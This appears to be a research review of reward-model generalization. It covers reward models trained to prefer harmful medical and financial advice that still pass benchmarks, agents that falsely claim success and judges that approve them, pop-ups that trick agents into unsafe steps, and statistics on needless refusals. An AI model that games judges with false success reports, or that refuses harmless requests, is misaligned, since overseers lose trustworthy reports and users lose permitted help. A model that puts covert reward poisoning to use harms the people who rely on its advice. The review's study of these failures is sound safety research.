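Reward models accept more bad answers to safety prompts in some languages than in others. Even in English, it is often unclear what a reward model has learned when it prefers harmless answers. If it scores a refusal above instructions for making a bomb, it may have learned a general concept of harm, that bombs are a forbidden topic, or that good answers start with an apology. Any of these would lead to the right choice here, but they lead to different choices when the training data didn't cover a kind of harm, or when someone asks a harmless question about explosives in mining.

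### Reversing a preference for sound advice

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice on one topic and checked whether the models' judgments on other topics also changed. If a reward model judges medical and legal advice separately, reversing its medical preferences should not change its legal ones.

Puri and Prakash started from two leading open reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. A language model wrote 1,000 pairs of responses giving medical advice and 1,000 pairs giving financial advice, each with one sound response and one plausible but harmful one. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure during a fever. Both responses identify a febrile seizure, but the sound one advises having a doctor see the child that day, while the harmful one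 calls an emergency visit unnecessary. Puri and Prakash marked the harmful response as chosen in every pair.

As a control, the researchers trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was chosen. A different language model wrote the test pairs. The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful response higher.

| Test pairs | Original model | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
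|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

The model preferred harmful advice 86% of the time after medical training and 97% after financial training, averaged over the seven advice topics outside its training data. The Qwen-based model averaged 90% and 95%.

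The control reached 9.5% across the eight advice topics. It may have learned more than politeness from its training pairs, because the politer responses were also longer, more hedged and less specific. The harmful responses in the test were also more hedged than the sound ones, so a learned preference for hedging could explain some of the 9.5%.

The reversal was much weaker on the open-ended questions and varied by question. When someone fed up with their husband asked what to do, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful response 69% of the time after medical training and 90% after financial training. On a question about historical figures, the rates were 0% and 3%. Of the two, only the first is a request for practical advice, like the training prompts.

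Results on *RewardBench 2* also suggest that the models did not come to prefer harmful answers in general. The Llama-based model's Safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training, whereas a consistent preference for harmful answers would give a score near 0. The training reversed the preference for sound advice but left the preference for refusing dangerous requests mostly intact.

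The model's overall score fell by only about 5 points, to 78.5% and 79.0%, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. A developer who downloaded one of the altered models and checked it with this benchmark probably wouldn't notice the change. Puri and Prakash didn't test whether a policy trained on the altered scores would start giving harmful advice.

These results show that the models represent bad advice broadly enough that training on one topic reverses their judgments on many others. But the feature these topics share may be narrower than harm. The instructions for writing the harmful medical responses specified a calm, confident tone and described the strongest examples as acknowledging a risk and then dismissing it. The financial instructions had the same structure. A reward model could have learned to favor advice that plays down risks, a preference that would apply to all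 eight topics but not to a question about historical figures.

### How a small rotation reverses the scores

A scalar reward model computes its score from the internal state h at the last token of the response and the weights w of its final layer:

r = w·h = |w| |h| cos α,

where α is the angle between w and h. Puri and Prakash found that training barely changed w or the length of h, so changes in the score came almost entirely from the angle. An angle below 90° gives a positive score and an angle above 90° a negative one. The table shows the average angles in the Llama-based model, with the scores that follow from the formula.

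| Training | Angle, sound | Angle, harmful | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

All three kinds of training made the two responses harder to separate. The angle between their internal states fell from about 28° to 4°, and both moved close to 90° from w, which shrank the margin. Only training on harmful advice also moved the harmful responses closer to w than the sound ones. The final difference was 1.0° to 1.4°, which was enough to reverse most preferences because both groups were close to 90°. After 10 of the 63 training steps, much of the shrinking had already happened, but the model still preferred the harmful response in only 3 to 8% of pairs.

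Puri and Prakash attribute the shrinking to narrow training in general, but it could also come from reward centering, a penalty they used to keep scores near zero. The penalty is usually a coefficient, 0.01 in their runs, times the square of the two scores' sum. If two sound responses each scored 30, the penalty would be 36, while the preference loss would be only 0.69. Training would then push scores toward zero whatever the pairs were about. Repeating the runs without the penalty would show how much of the shrinking it causes.

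They also conclude that reward models are easier to reverse than the language models they come from. Direct preference optimization on the same pairs raised Llama 3.1's preference for harmful responses from 25% to between 67% and 71%, and Qwen3's from 23% to about 30%. However, they measured which response had the higher probability per token, while direct preference optimization trains the change in probability. A harmful response can become much more likely and still be less likely than the sound one, so the comparison may understate what the language models learned.

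### Harms and rules missing from the training data

The experiment doesn't show whether reward models can detect new harms. Before the harmful training, both models preferred the sound response on all 799 advice pairs, and their original training data may well have covered all eight topics. The reversal shows that their judgments on these topics have some shared basis. It doesn't show that a model trained only to reject bad medical advice would also reject bad legal advice.

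A direct test would be to train a reward model on data that excludes one category of harm, such as fraud, and then measure its accuracy on that category. Le and colleagues didn't hold out categories this way when they compared harmlessness datasets.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, come close to this test by holding out safety policies, meaning sets of written rules about what a chatbot may say. Their reward model reads the rules along with the conversation and estimates whether the last response is safe under them. They built it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using existing safety datasets and two kinds of added training data:

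- **New rules:** A language model writes one extra rule that a conversation would break and one that it would not. Adding the first rule changes the correct label from safe to unsafe, so the reward model has to read the rules.
- **Stricter and looser rules:** The same response appears under two versions of a rule, and the reward model learns to give it a lower safety score under the stricter one.

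The table shows F1 scores for detecting unsafe responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged responses that are unsafe and the share of unsafe responses that the model flags. BeaverTails was part of the training data, although the test used separate examples. CoSApien and DynaBench contain policies that were not in the training data.

| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
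| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no further training | 76.2 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Trained without the added data | 89.8 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| Trained with the added data | 91.1 | 94.6 | 75.8 |

Without the added data, training raised F1 by almost 14 points on BeaverTails but by only 1 point on CoSApien, and lowered it by almost 7 on DynaBench. The model got better at applying familiar rules but not new ones, as one would expect if it had learned a list of forbidden topics. Most of the improvement on new policies came from adding new rules to the training conversations.

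A new policy doesn't always involve a new harm, though. For example, a film production company's rules might allow violent scenes that a general policy forbids, but both policies cover violence. CoSApien is also small, with 200 prompts.

Another test by Jiang and colleagues suggests that their model has learned something beyond the written rules. The model flagged 84% of responses that broke a particular BeaverTails rule. It still flagged about 72% after the researchers deleted that rule from the policy, and the rate fell to about 14% only when the policy explicitly allowed such responses. The model may have learned a general idea of harm, but it had trained on these categories and may have remembered them.

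Studies of other kinds of models suggest that safety training often works worse on rare or unfamiliar harms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), policies trained with direct preference optimization gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in more common categories. Some categories may also be harder regardless of how many examples they have. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), a detector of harmful combinations of images and text had an average F1 of 80.8 on its own dataset but only 47.3 and 49.8 on two others.

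Such failures can occur even when the underlying language model is able to recognize harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal states to detect malicious requests. The classifiers relied on surface patterns and failed on unfamiliar data, although the same language models classified requests accurately when asked directly. A scalar reward model also computes its score from an internal state, so it could have a similar problem. But its training usually changes the whole network, which gives it more opportunity to learn features that generalize better than surface patterns.

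*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that was not used to train its reward and harm models. Policies trained with those models gave less harmful answers to these requests than the starting policy did. But the requests may involve kinds of harm that were in the models' training data, so this does not test held-out categories either.

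### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Reward models can also be too cautious. Asking how to kill a Python process is harmless, although a similar question about a person would not be. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, along with questions that are dangerous. *RewardBench* uses it to test reward models, with 250 pairs in which the helpful answer should score higher and 154 in which the refusal should.

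Lambert and colleagues found large errors in both directions among the reward models of 2024. The table shows pairwise accuracy on the two sets.

| Reward model | Refusal is correct | Helpful answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 66.2% | 94.8% |
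| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 51.3% | 92.4% |

ArmoRM and Starling did well on both sets. StableLM and Qwen often preferred needless refusals, while UltraRM and Zephyr often preferred answers to dangerous requests.

If a reward model preferred refusals equally often for dangerous and harmless requests, its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Qwen's add up to 122%, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of request. UltraRM's add up to 161%, so it distinguished them better, even though its average over all of *RewardBench*'s safety tests was much lower (54.3%, compared with 76.3% for Qwen).

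The average favors Qwen because refusals are correct in 490 of the 740 safety pairs. A model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 66% of the pairs without reading the request. Later reward models have high averages, such as the 92.7% for an 8-billion-weight Skywork model in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025). But an average doesn't show whether a model's remaining errors are mostly preferences for needless refusals or for harmful answers.

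A reward model may learn to rely on refusal wording if refusals are nearly always the safe answer in its training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in safety filters, which are classifiers rather than reward models. Many were more likely to misjudge harmful text as harmless when it also contained refusal wording. Filters trained on a wider variety of safe answers were much less affected.

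### Needless refusals as rejected answers

The choice of training pairs can strongly affect how a model treats refusals. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of Zephyr-7B that differed only in how developers had filtered their preference data. One scored 74.3% on the safety tests and the other 61.0%, a difference the researchers link to the removal of refusals from the data.

Developers can also add pairs in which the refusal is the worse answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open language model, describes safety data that does this for a generative reward model:

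| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response | An unsafe response |
| Safe | An ordinary answer that passed a safety check | A needless refusal |

Five open language models wrote candidate responses, and the developers picked one pair at random for each prompt. They mixed these pairs with general preference data to train a model built on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The trained model reasons about two responses, rates how helpful each one is and ranks them.

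If safe and harmful prompts are both common in the data, neither "prefer the refusal" nor "prefer the answer" works as a general rule, so the reward model has to take the prompt into account. But if the safe prompts are about cooking and the harmful ones about weapons, the model could go by topic instead of judging harm. It learns more about judging harm when the safe prompts sound dangerous.

A reward model might also learn to reject needless refusals by their wording alone, because the developers used special prompt templates to produce them and a different method to produce the safe responses to harmful prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the reward model improved on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test, but gives no separate result for needless refusals, so the effect of these pairs is unknown.

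Some developers use a separate judge to penalize refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a policy on harmless prompts with the average of two rewards. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the original model in Puri and Prakash's main experiment, provides one reward, which encourages helpful answers. GPT-5-mini provides the other by rating how strongly a response refuses, from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation.

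### Judging the output instead of the request

Both XSTest and the NVIDIA data divide requests into those a chatbot should answer and those it should refuse. Many requests don't fit either group, because the same information can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. The model gave technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering problem, answering in full, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

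OpenAI therefore changed its training for GPT-5 to reward safe and helpful output, whatever the request sounds like. The reward for a response is

r = h · s,

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and a clear explanation of a refusal. Suppose a dangerous answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview without dangerous details has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the overview. Under OpenAI's revised rules, for example, a chatbot may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not give practical instructions.

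Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. External reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety rules, rated 90% of responses safe from the model trained with the new method and 87% from the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones, but these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

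The automatic helpfulness ratings exaggerate the improvement on malicious requests. A hard refusal gets the lowest possible score, while safety advice or alternatives, which the new training encourages, count as more helpful. The two similar models also imitated different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

Judging the output often removes the need to guess a user's intent, but the reward model then has to judge how much an answer would help someone cause harm, which can take expert knowledge in fields such as biology. OpenAI's method also assigns each request to a safety category with its own written rules, so it doesn't show whether a reward model can recognize a harm that nobody has written a rule for. Generative reward models can receive similar but more general instructions. Su and colleagues tell theirs to judge what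 a response actually delivers and to treat refusing a harmless request as a real failure.

Multiplying the scores also lets a policy trade some safety for more helpfulness. A response with h = 0.95 and s = 0.8 earns 0.76, more than the 0.67 for one with h = 0.7 and s = 0.95. Jiang and colleagues, who also multiply safety by helpfulness, saw this trade-off in practice. They trained policies with reinforcement learning under five sets of rules, taking the safety score from either their reward model or the original Llama model. Under all five, the policies trained with their reward model had a higher combined score but a lower safety score. Under the rules for a game developer, safety fell from 0.87 to 0.80 while helpfulness, measured on a separate scale, rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

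## Long texts, conversations and agent trajectories

In nearly all the tests described so far, a reward model scored one answer to one request, and the text it had to read was short. Developers also use reward models on answers about whole books, on conversations with dozens of turns, and on agents, which are language models that act through a browser or other software. The evidence for a judgment may then be thousands of words before the answer, and an otherwise good report may have one false sentence in the middle. An agent may also say that it bought a box of cereal when it only put it in the cart, so its final message isn't enough to show whether the task succeeded.

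### Long inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether four generative judges, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, could pick the better of two answers about a text. Some questions concerned a single document, and others required facts scattered through filler. Most judges did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none stayed reliably above it on longer texts.

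At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0% on the scattered facts. A judge that guessed at random on the 150 pairs would get about 75 right, so the model must have either preferred the wrong answer every time or failed to give a usable verdict. The second is far more likely, because Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignored the required output format, and an unreadable verdict earns no points. Some judges also wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

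The full benchmark, Long-RewardBench, covers seven tasks, including summaries, code and safety. The table shows pairwise accuracy by input length, before and after the training that Tang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Long-text training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | No | 44.0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | No | 65.4% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
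| | Yes | 65.4% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.9% | 48.2% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| | Yes | 60.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 61.4% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 80.8% |

Most models on the full benchmark scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 74.9% at that length. Gemma's zeros occur because Gemma 2 can process only about 8,000 tokens at once. Context limits are not the only problem, though, because Con-J can process 32,000 tokens but was already well below 50% at 16,000.

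The columns are hard to compare because the mix of tasks changes with length. Summaries and safety prompts make up 60% of the items at 4,000 tokens, while there are no safety prompts at 128,000. This may be why Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did best on the longest texts.

The proposed training has two stages. The first needs correct judgments of answers about very long texts, which even strong models can't supply reliably, so Tang and colleagues picked out the passages relevant to a question and had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. They then added irrelevant passages to bring the text to full length and trained the judge to give the same verdict on the long version. The second stage rewards verdicts that match their explanations. Several reward models score each answer separately, and the judge learns to prefer explanations for the consensus score over those for outlying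 scores.

Conventional ways of extending the input limit had made judges worse on short texts. With the two-stage training, Con-J kept its accuracy on *RewardBench* (84.4% before and 84.3% after), though Qwen3-8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. The gains on long texts are large, but Con-J gained nothing at 4,000 tokens and almost nothing at 8,000, where most of its verdicts had already been usable. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, both trained models were still close to 50%. The improvement therefore probably comes more from answering in the right form than from judging better.

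Results from scalar reward models support this reading, because these models always output a number and can't fail on format. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, without any long-text training, scored 59 to 83% on the seven tasks. Its average, weighted by the number of pairs in each task, was about 72%, higher than that of any generative model in the table across all lengths. Training it on long texts raised its accuracy on questions about documents from 64.6% to 74.2% but lowered it on summaries and safety, leaving the weighted average at 72%. An older scalar model, GRM-Llama3-8B, reached only 56%, so avoiding format failures isn't enough for high accuracy.

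It is also unclear how much of the long text a reward model has to read to do well on this test. Tang and colleagues made many of the worse answers by removing all or part of the text given to the answering model. These answers may be vague or incomplete in ways a judge can notice without reading the document. Rerunning the test without giving the judges the document would show how much they use it.

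### Long answers and the position of an error

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. In four of the five categories, the reward model picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it chooses between two. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for every category except mathematical reasoning.

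Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models in the test, had the best overall score, 74.9%. It had scored almost the same on *RewardBench 2*, where answers are much shorter. The larger Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%, compared with 84.1% on *RewardBench 2*. Long answers therefore lower some reward models' scores but not others', which can change the ranking.

Judges trained to compare two answers often failed when they had to choose among four. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid response 69% of the time and scored 25.1%. If both figures cover the same prompts, about 80% of its valid responses were correct. As with long inputs, a judge can score low even if it can tell good answers from bad.

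To find out whether the position of an error matters, Huang and colleagues ran a controlled test:

1. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
2. The researchers inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer, about one for every 1,000 tokens.
3. They inserted similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places in the other copy.
4. A reward model had to give the second copy the higher score.

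GPT-4o, the generative judge, did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse on longer ones, even though they contained more errors. It most often missed errors in the middle of an answer. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, held up better as answers got longer, but it was best at detecting errors near the end.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned to focus on the end of its input because preference pairs share the same prompt and differ only after it. Another possible cause is that a scalar score is computed from the internal state at the last token, which may have lost information from early in the text. Either way, training a policy on such scores would penalize errors early in a long answer less. The test included only one model of each kind, so it can't establish that all scalar or generative models behave this way.

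In another experiment, Huang and colleagues sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. The scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, so preferences learned from shorter answers carried over to longer ones. The generative models generally did better after training on longer texts.

### Judging what an agent did

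An agent works in steps. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot, writes some reasoning and takes an action, which leads to the next observation. The record of a run is called a trajectory:

trajectory = o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ,

where o is an observation, r the reasoning and a the action. A reward model has to infer from this record whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

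For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of four language models on web tasks, including shopping, forum posts and office software. Experts decided whether each run had succeeded, and the researchers compared these decisions with those of 12 prompted language models acting as judges and with the results of the rules that benchmark designers had written for each task.

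| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written for each task | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final page's structure | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page's structure | 64.3% | 89.8% |

Precision is the share of approved runs that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge approved. No judge reached 70% precision. If a developer trained an agent on the runs that GPT-4o approved, about 30% of those runs would be failures.

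The rules wrongly approved fewer runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. For example, one task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the park's name, so an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails. Such errors can change which agent scores higher. On one benchmark, WebArena, the rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, with success rates of 29.5% and 25.6%, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead, 42.3% to 33.3%.

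The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge approved the run. GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% when it was given only the agent's reasoning and actions, 64.5% when a screenshot of the final page was added, and 62.1% when both the screenshot and the page's structure were added. These small gains suggest that judges depend heavily on the agent's account. A policy trained on these verdicts could get failed runs approved by convincingly describing them as successes.

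*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, is a similar test for agents that operate desktop software. It contains 272 expert-labeled trajectories, about half of them successful, and labels for 346 individual steps. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V-106B, judged 82% of trajectories correctly but only 68% of steps. The team had chosen difficult steps, either good ones that were not obvious or bad ones that looked reasonable.

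The team made the verdicts more reliable by using three combinations of judge and prompt and accepting a verdict only when all three agreed. About 90% of the approvals and 93% of the rejections were then correct, but the published rates imply that roughly a third of the runs got no verdict. That may be acceptable when a developer can easily collect more runs. Requiring agreement doesn't help when the screenshots lack the evidence. In one task, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and no screenshot showed the file's size, which a short program could check directly.

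### Single steps and unsafe actions

Despite its similar name, *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a different test. It contains 1,136 pairs of possible next steps for agents that process images as well as text. The tasks include using websites, driving a car and planning a trip. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 61.6%.

| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety: websites | Safety: physical tasks |
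|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4% | 69.6% | 23.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 73.2% | 17.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 71.2% | 15.0% | 29.9% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.8% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 54.9% |

The website safety pairs use pop-ups designed to trick the agent into an unsafe action. Strong judges preferred the unsafe step about four times out of five, while the much weaker Phi-3.5-vision was close to chance. The pop-up can probably mislead the judge as well as the agent, since both see the same screenshot, so the reward model would fail when the agent needs correcting.

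These scores exaggerate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because Men and colleagues used three small models to filter out easy pairs. The ranking of judges still seems useful. When five of the judges guided an agent's search on 100 web tasks, their benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the agent's success, though five is a small sample.

### Conversations with tools

A conversation adds another difficulty, because the user can change the request along the way. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents that talk to a user and call software tools. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same task and tools. Language models chose the better one, and in a sample of pairs, two people independently made the same choice most of the time.

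The table shows pairwise accuracy on some of the planning and safety tasks, and the average over all seven parts of the benchmark. In the multi-turn tasks, the user speaks more than once.

| Model | Type | Hard planning, single-turn | Hard planning, multi-turn | Safety refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 74.7% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 74.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
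| GPT-5 | Prompted | 62.2% | 45.8% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 70.8% | 62.1% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 72.2% | 61.4% | 53.9% | 65.9% |

All five models did worse on hard planning when the conversation had several turns. The multi-turn trajectories were also about 50% longer, so the number of turns may not be the cause. With only 73 pairs, GPT-5's score of 45.8% is compatible with guessing. One typical mistake did result from the conversation itself. When a user changed the request midway, weak judges often preferred the agent that had carried out the original plan.

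Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was highest in conversations of medium length and lower in both short and very long ones. The short conversations may be harder because many of them test whether an agent should use a tool at all, and judges tended to reward unnecessary tool calls.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy was stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for judges that read both trajectories at once, which doubles the input. Scalar models, which score one trajectory at a time, declined more gradually. But the evidence for a collapse above 32,000 tokens is weak, because very few pairs can be that long. The longest single trajectory has under 30,000 tokens, and the averages are between 1,200 and 6,600.

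The safety results are a stronger reason for caution about choosing a judge for agents by its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.3% on the Safety category of *RewardBench 2* but 53.9% on the safety pairs in Plan-RewardBench. In *RewardBench 2*, it has to recognize that a response should decline a request, whereas the worse trajectory in Plan-RewardBench may also contain a refusal, but only after the agent has taken several steps toward the harm. Judges also let a long run of helpful turns outweigh a violation at the end. The 53.9% is imprecise because there are only 51 safety pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

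### New environments and new agents

These benchmarks mostly test models that weren't trained to judge agents, so they show little about whether a reward model trained on some agent tasks can judge others. *CUARewardBench* tested one such model, SE-WSM, which was trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in Chrome. It was right on 54.8% of runs across ten kinds of software, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right on 59.6% with the same prompt. SE-WSM had become very strict, approving only 20% of successful runs. A more lenient threshold might recover some of the loss, but the case shows that narrow training can make a judge less useful elsewhere.

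Training on more varied tasks worked better in *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which used three environments: an online shop, a simulated household and a set of simulated science experiments. An agent explored many runs of each task, branching at different steps. The researchers set the value of each state to the average final reward of the runs that continued from it, a method similar to Math-Shepherd's. They trained a scalar model built on Llama 3 8B to predict these values. The resulting process reward model learned from outcomes in the environment, without human preferences.

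They tested it by best-of-N selection, using it to choose among five attempts at each task by an untrained Llama 3 8B agent. The table compares this with a single run in which the agent always took its most likely action, and with a prompted Llama 3 8B judge choosing among five attempts. Scores measure success or partial progress.

| Environment | In training | Single run | Prompted judge | AgentRM |
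|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (shopping) | Yes | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| Alfworld (household) | Yes | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| Sciworld (experiments) | Yes | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| Babyai (moving around rooms) | No | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventure) | No | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| Pddl (planning games) | No | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up information) | No | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
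| ToolOperation (editing lists and sheets) | No | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

AgentRM improved on the single run in five of the six new environments and did worse in the sixth, Pddl. Its average gain was 9.7 points in the new environments and 7.6 points in the three it was trained on, so it did not simply memorize the training tasks. The largest gains were in Babyai, which resembles two of the training environments, and in Maze, which seems to have only 25 tasks. On ToolQuery, the prompted judge did slightly better than AgentRM, so AgentRM's gain there may not come from its training.

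A random pick from the five attempts would also be a better baseline than a single run, because it would separate the effect of sampling from that of the reward model. Five varied attempts may be better or worse on average than one run that takes the most likely action at each step.

Xia and colleagues then applied the same reward model to agents whose runs it had not trained on. The table shows the average change from a single run to the best of five, separately for the three training environments and the six new ones.

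| Agent | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.0 | +5.4 |
| AgentGen (a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B) | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | +10.7 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +19.1 | +8.0 |

The reward model helped every agent on average, including one almost nine times its size. A stronger agent is more likely to produce at least one good run in five, so there is more often a good run for the reward model to find. But for the two largest agents, the gains were much bigger in the training environments than in the new ones. This suggests that the reward model generalizes to an unfamiliar agent more easily when it has been trained on the task.

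This is plausible because a new agent changes how a run looks, while a new environment can also change what makes a run succeed. Buying the right item in a familiar shop counts as success whichever agent does it, but in an unfamiliar planning game the reward model may fail to identify which moves lead to the goal. The small agents were an exception, gaining slightly more in new environments.

A reward model can also fail when the two kinds of change occur together. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3, although it had raised the ToolQuery scores of Llama agents with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Without ToolQuery, Qwen's average gain in new environments would be 9.4 points. Xia and colleagues don't explain the drop. A developer who had tested the reward model on ToolQuery with Llama, and on other tasks with Qwen, would have had no reason to expect it.

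Training on outcomes may have made AgentRM less dependent on the agent's account than the prompted judges were. When Xia and colleagues retrained it without the agent's written reasoning, its overall score hardly changed (61.1 instead of 61.5). Removing both the reasoning and the observations lowered the overall score to 58.3 and the Maze score from 80 to 44. The reward model apparently relied mainly on the actions. The experiment doesn't show whether false claims of success would mislead the version that reads the reasoning.

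A reward model trained on all three environments did better in most of the nine environments than one trained on only one. But what it learned did not extend to other kinds of work. When it picked the best of five solutions, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 81.1% to 79.1%, and accuracy on competition mathematics and programming rose by less than a percentage point.

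## Creative writing

No objective test can settle which of two short stories is better, as one can settle whether an agent bought the right item. Readers' preferences are the only standard, and readers differ. Reward models trained on general preferences may learn little about this standard, because in many of their training pairs one answer is better only because it is more accurate or follows the request more closely.

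Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove such differences. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, which they made as follows:

1. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full prompts. One asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard.
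2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.
3. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.
4. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish).
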